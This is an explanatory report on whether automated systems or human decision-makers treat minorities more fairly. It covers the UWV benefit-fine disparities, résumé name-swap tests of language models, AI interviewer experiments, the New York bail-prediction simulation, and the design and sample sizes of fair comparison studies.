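In October 2026, Dutch journalists revealed an internal analysis of fines at UWV, an agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,682 files from the agency's fraud unit. People with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44% of the files but 74% of the fines in the region that includes Amsterdam and Utrecht, and for 36% of the files but 71% of the fines in the south.

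In the Amsterdam region, people with non-Dutch surnames received about 3.6 times as many fines per file as people with Dutch surnames ((74 / 44) / (26 / 56) = 3.6). In the south, the ratio was about 4.4. Their fines were also larger, and in the south they paid 98% of the total, although the analysts examined fewer files there.

These figures do not prove that staff treated similar cases differently. EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) says it is not known exactly which files the analysts compared, so the two groups may have broken different rules. The agency told the news agency ANP that the data and method were too poor to support conclusions, according to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026). But it did not do the follow-up research its analysts recommended. A former personnel officer told EenVandaag that departing staff had described extra screening of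 people with foreign names, and others reported racist remarks about claimants.

None of these reports mentions an algorithm, and one member of parliament blamed the agency's staff rather than its systems. Software may still have influenced which files the unit opened. In a report on 2020, UWV listed its own data analysis as a source of cases, alongside outside tips and staff reports. Maarten Camps, then the agency's chairman, later wrote that enforcement still used one automated risk scan.

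The unit also had a written instruction from 2015 that listed an applicant's country of origin as a possible sign of a sham employment contract. The agency says that staff never used this criterion and that it dropped it in 2020, though the words remained legible until 2026. The case is therefore good evidence that disparities can be large when staff decide on the fines, but it does not separate human bias from the effects of software. Amsterdam's caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others.

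### Language models reading résumés

Researchers often test language models as economists test employers, by changing only the name on a résumé. In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. Each case was a statistical comparison between groups, not an applicant, so the percentages measure how often the models favoured a group but not by how much.

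Many later studies tested models that answer questions, and often found the opposite preference. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one from 2025, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that Black women benefited in that study, so an average for all Black applicants could have hidden both effects. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 22 models on 70 professions in which nearly all preferred women.

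*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the test most similar to the US experiment on employers. The researchers took about 6,000 real job advertisements and created four pairs of applicants for each, identical except that one applicant in each pair had a Black name and the other a white name. They then told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call each applicant.

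Only pairs that received different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation. But it is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result.

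The table shows which group each of four models called back more often, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White applicants, by 2.12 | Men, by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black applicants, by 1.04 | Women, by 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the tested models released since 2024 clearly favoured white applicants or men. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to align their models first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models had been trained. A preference for Black applicants is still unequal treatment, and a woman rejected by one model may not benefit from another model that favours women for one job.

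### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, while a 70-billion-weight version released later the same year had no clear gap. An employer therefore cannot assume that a good result for one model applies to another from the same company.

The result also depends on what a model is asked, so one that favours women when choosing whom to call could still suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions and asked them to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by between 1.0% and 2.8%.

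The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but the male ones also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When both versions had the same descriptions, male names and pronouns clearly raised the estimate in only three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one acting as a senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in every case. Removing names would therefore leave part of the gap.

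*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a reliable difference after allowing for the number of tests. Asking a model to rate people instead of ranking them affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

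Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks showed in 2025 that instructing language models not to discriminate worked in simple prompts but failed when the prompts included realistic context, such as details about the employer. With that context, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A vendor that tested its product only with simple prompts could miss the bias.

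Even a realistic test of names covers only one kind of discrimination. A model that ignored names could still give lower scores to applicants with foreign qualifications or a career break to care for children. The games that pymetrics used did not show applicants' names, and Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact. The experiment on large employers has the same limit, because its fictitious applicants had similar records. The records of real applicants from different groups may differ, partly because of past discrimination.

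### AI interviewers

Experiments with real applicants avoid some of these problems. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were hired and still in the job after a month. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also less likely to report discrimination based on sex.

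The experiment is strong evidence that an AI interviewer can work well for applicants as a whole. But its main results combine all applicants, so they do not show how well it worked for people with a speech impairment or an unfamiliar accent. Human recruiters also still made the decisions, so the experiment did not test whether AI would choose more fairly.

Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci (2024) studied fairness more directly in two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Using AI narrowed the gap between the number of men and women who completed their applications. Human evaluators rated women lower than men when working without AI scores, but not when shown the scores. Here the product improved on the existing process for women, but the experiments do not show that it would do the same for ethnic minorities or disabled people.

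### The bail study

The classic argument that prediction could reduce disparities comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail. According to *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to pay for their release, and their amounts were $9,923 higher. These gaps could reflect prejudice, differences in risk, or both.

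Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past cases in New York City and asked what would have happened if the model, rather than the judges, had decided whom to release. Nobody can know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. If the court assigns cases roughly at random, both groups of judges should see similar defendants. The researchers can let the model choose the ten riskiest of the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released, and treat those ten as jailed. They know how the other 80 behaved, because the lenient judges released them, and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

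In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here included failing to return to court. Large gains were also possible while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail, but this required an extra rule, because ranking defendants by risk alone left the racial mix about the same. Releasing each racial group at the same rate gave up only a small part of the reduction in crime.

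Judges did worse partly because they reacted to details that did not help predict behaviour. A later study by Ashesh Rambachan, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This estimate does not show that a model would improve on every judge.

This is the best evidence that a data-first system could help minorities by replacing flawed human decisions, but it comes from a simulation, and judges who receive a real score can ignore it. Some of the recorded outcomes depend on where the police make arrests. A critic could add that a model for choosing whom to jail is a poor response to missed court dates if a reminder or a lift to court would have been enough.

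### What a fair comparison needs

Much of the argument compares people in one study with a model in another. Employers in the US experiment faced real costs and had other applicants to consider when they chose whether to contact someone, whereas the language models answered "yes" or "no" about one applicant at a time. A similar gap in both studies does not mean a company would get the same result by replacing its recruiters with that model. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) adapts a method economists use to study recruiters, but leaves direct comparison with people to future research.

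A fair comparison gives people and the model the same cases, with the same information, and judges both against the same outcome. That outcome should not be whether an earlier caseworker approved the application, because the caseworkers would then be marking their own work. It also needs error rates for each group. Suppose recruiters and a model assess the same applicants, with these results:

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Recruiters | Model |
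|---|---|---|
| Majority | 30% | 10% |
| Minority | 40% | 30% |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points |

The model makes fewer mistakes about minority applicants but doubles the gap between the groups. If everyone who qualifies receives something, such as a benefit, minority applicants are better off with the model. If there are only a few jobs, they may lose out, because they now compete with many more majority applicants who passed the screening. Anyone who calls the model "less biased" needs to say which of these comparisons they mean.

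A model with a small bias can also affect far more people than a single recruiter with a much larger one. If a vendor's model handles a million applications a year from Black applicants, a gap of one percentage point means 10,000 fewer callbacks for them. The same vendor's models can also reject the same applicant at several employers. But the vendor can correct its model for every customer at once, while employers would have to retrain thousands of recruiters.

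Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 100 people, and 30 of them win an appeal. A model wrongly rejects 80, but only five of them win an appeal because the rest cannot find out what to dispute. The model makes fewer mistakes but leaves 75 people wrongly rejected, compared with 70 for the caseworkers.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that each common kind of study misses something. Sending fictitious applications does not reveal how an employer reached its decision, studying one employer does not show what happens to the same people at others, and inspecting a model does not show what happens once employers use it. An organisation therefore needs to combine several kinds of evidence about its own product.

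### A study that would settle the question for one product

For a welfare office that wants a model to choose applications for checking, a convincing study could work as follows:

1. The office and representatives of claimants agree in advance on what counts as a mistake, which groups to compare and how large a gap would stop the project.
2. Caseworkers and the model separately assess the same new applications, without seeing each other's choices.
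3. Investigators check all the applications that either selected and a random sample of the rest, without knowing who selected them. Counting each case in the random sample for the unchecked cases it represents gives an estimate of what both missed.
4. If the model does well, the office randomly assigns later applications to the existing process, to the process with the model, or to an alternative such as a call to help the applicant correct the form.
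5. The office compares wrongful investigations, missed problems and unpaid benefits for each group, both before and after appeals.

The random assignment would show how staff behave when they have the model's advice, which could differ from how staff or the model perform alone. Testing the alternative process as well would answer the critics' question, because a model might do better than caseworkers but worse than a telephone call.

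Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an employer wanted to know whether a model changed a racial gap in callbacks by 2.1 percentage points, the size of the gap in the US experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with two groups of equal size, it would need about

n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

applicants from each group in each process, where p is the callback rate, d is the change to detect, and 7.84 comes from the usual standards for significance and power. With p = 0.24 and d = 0.021, n is about 13,000, or 52,000 applicants for two processes. Amsterdam's live pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications.

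This is harder still when the minority is small. If it makes up 2% of applicants, the employer would need about 325,000 applicants in each process to include about 6,500 of its members. A vendor with many customers might reach that number by combining their results, if it also checked each job separately. A single employer would have to look for larger gaps or rely on volunteers and interviews.
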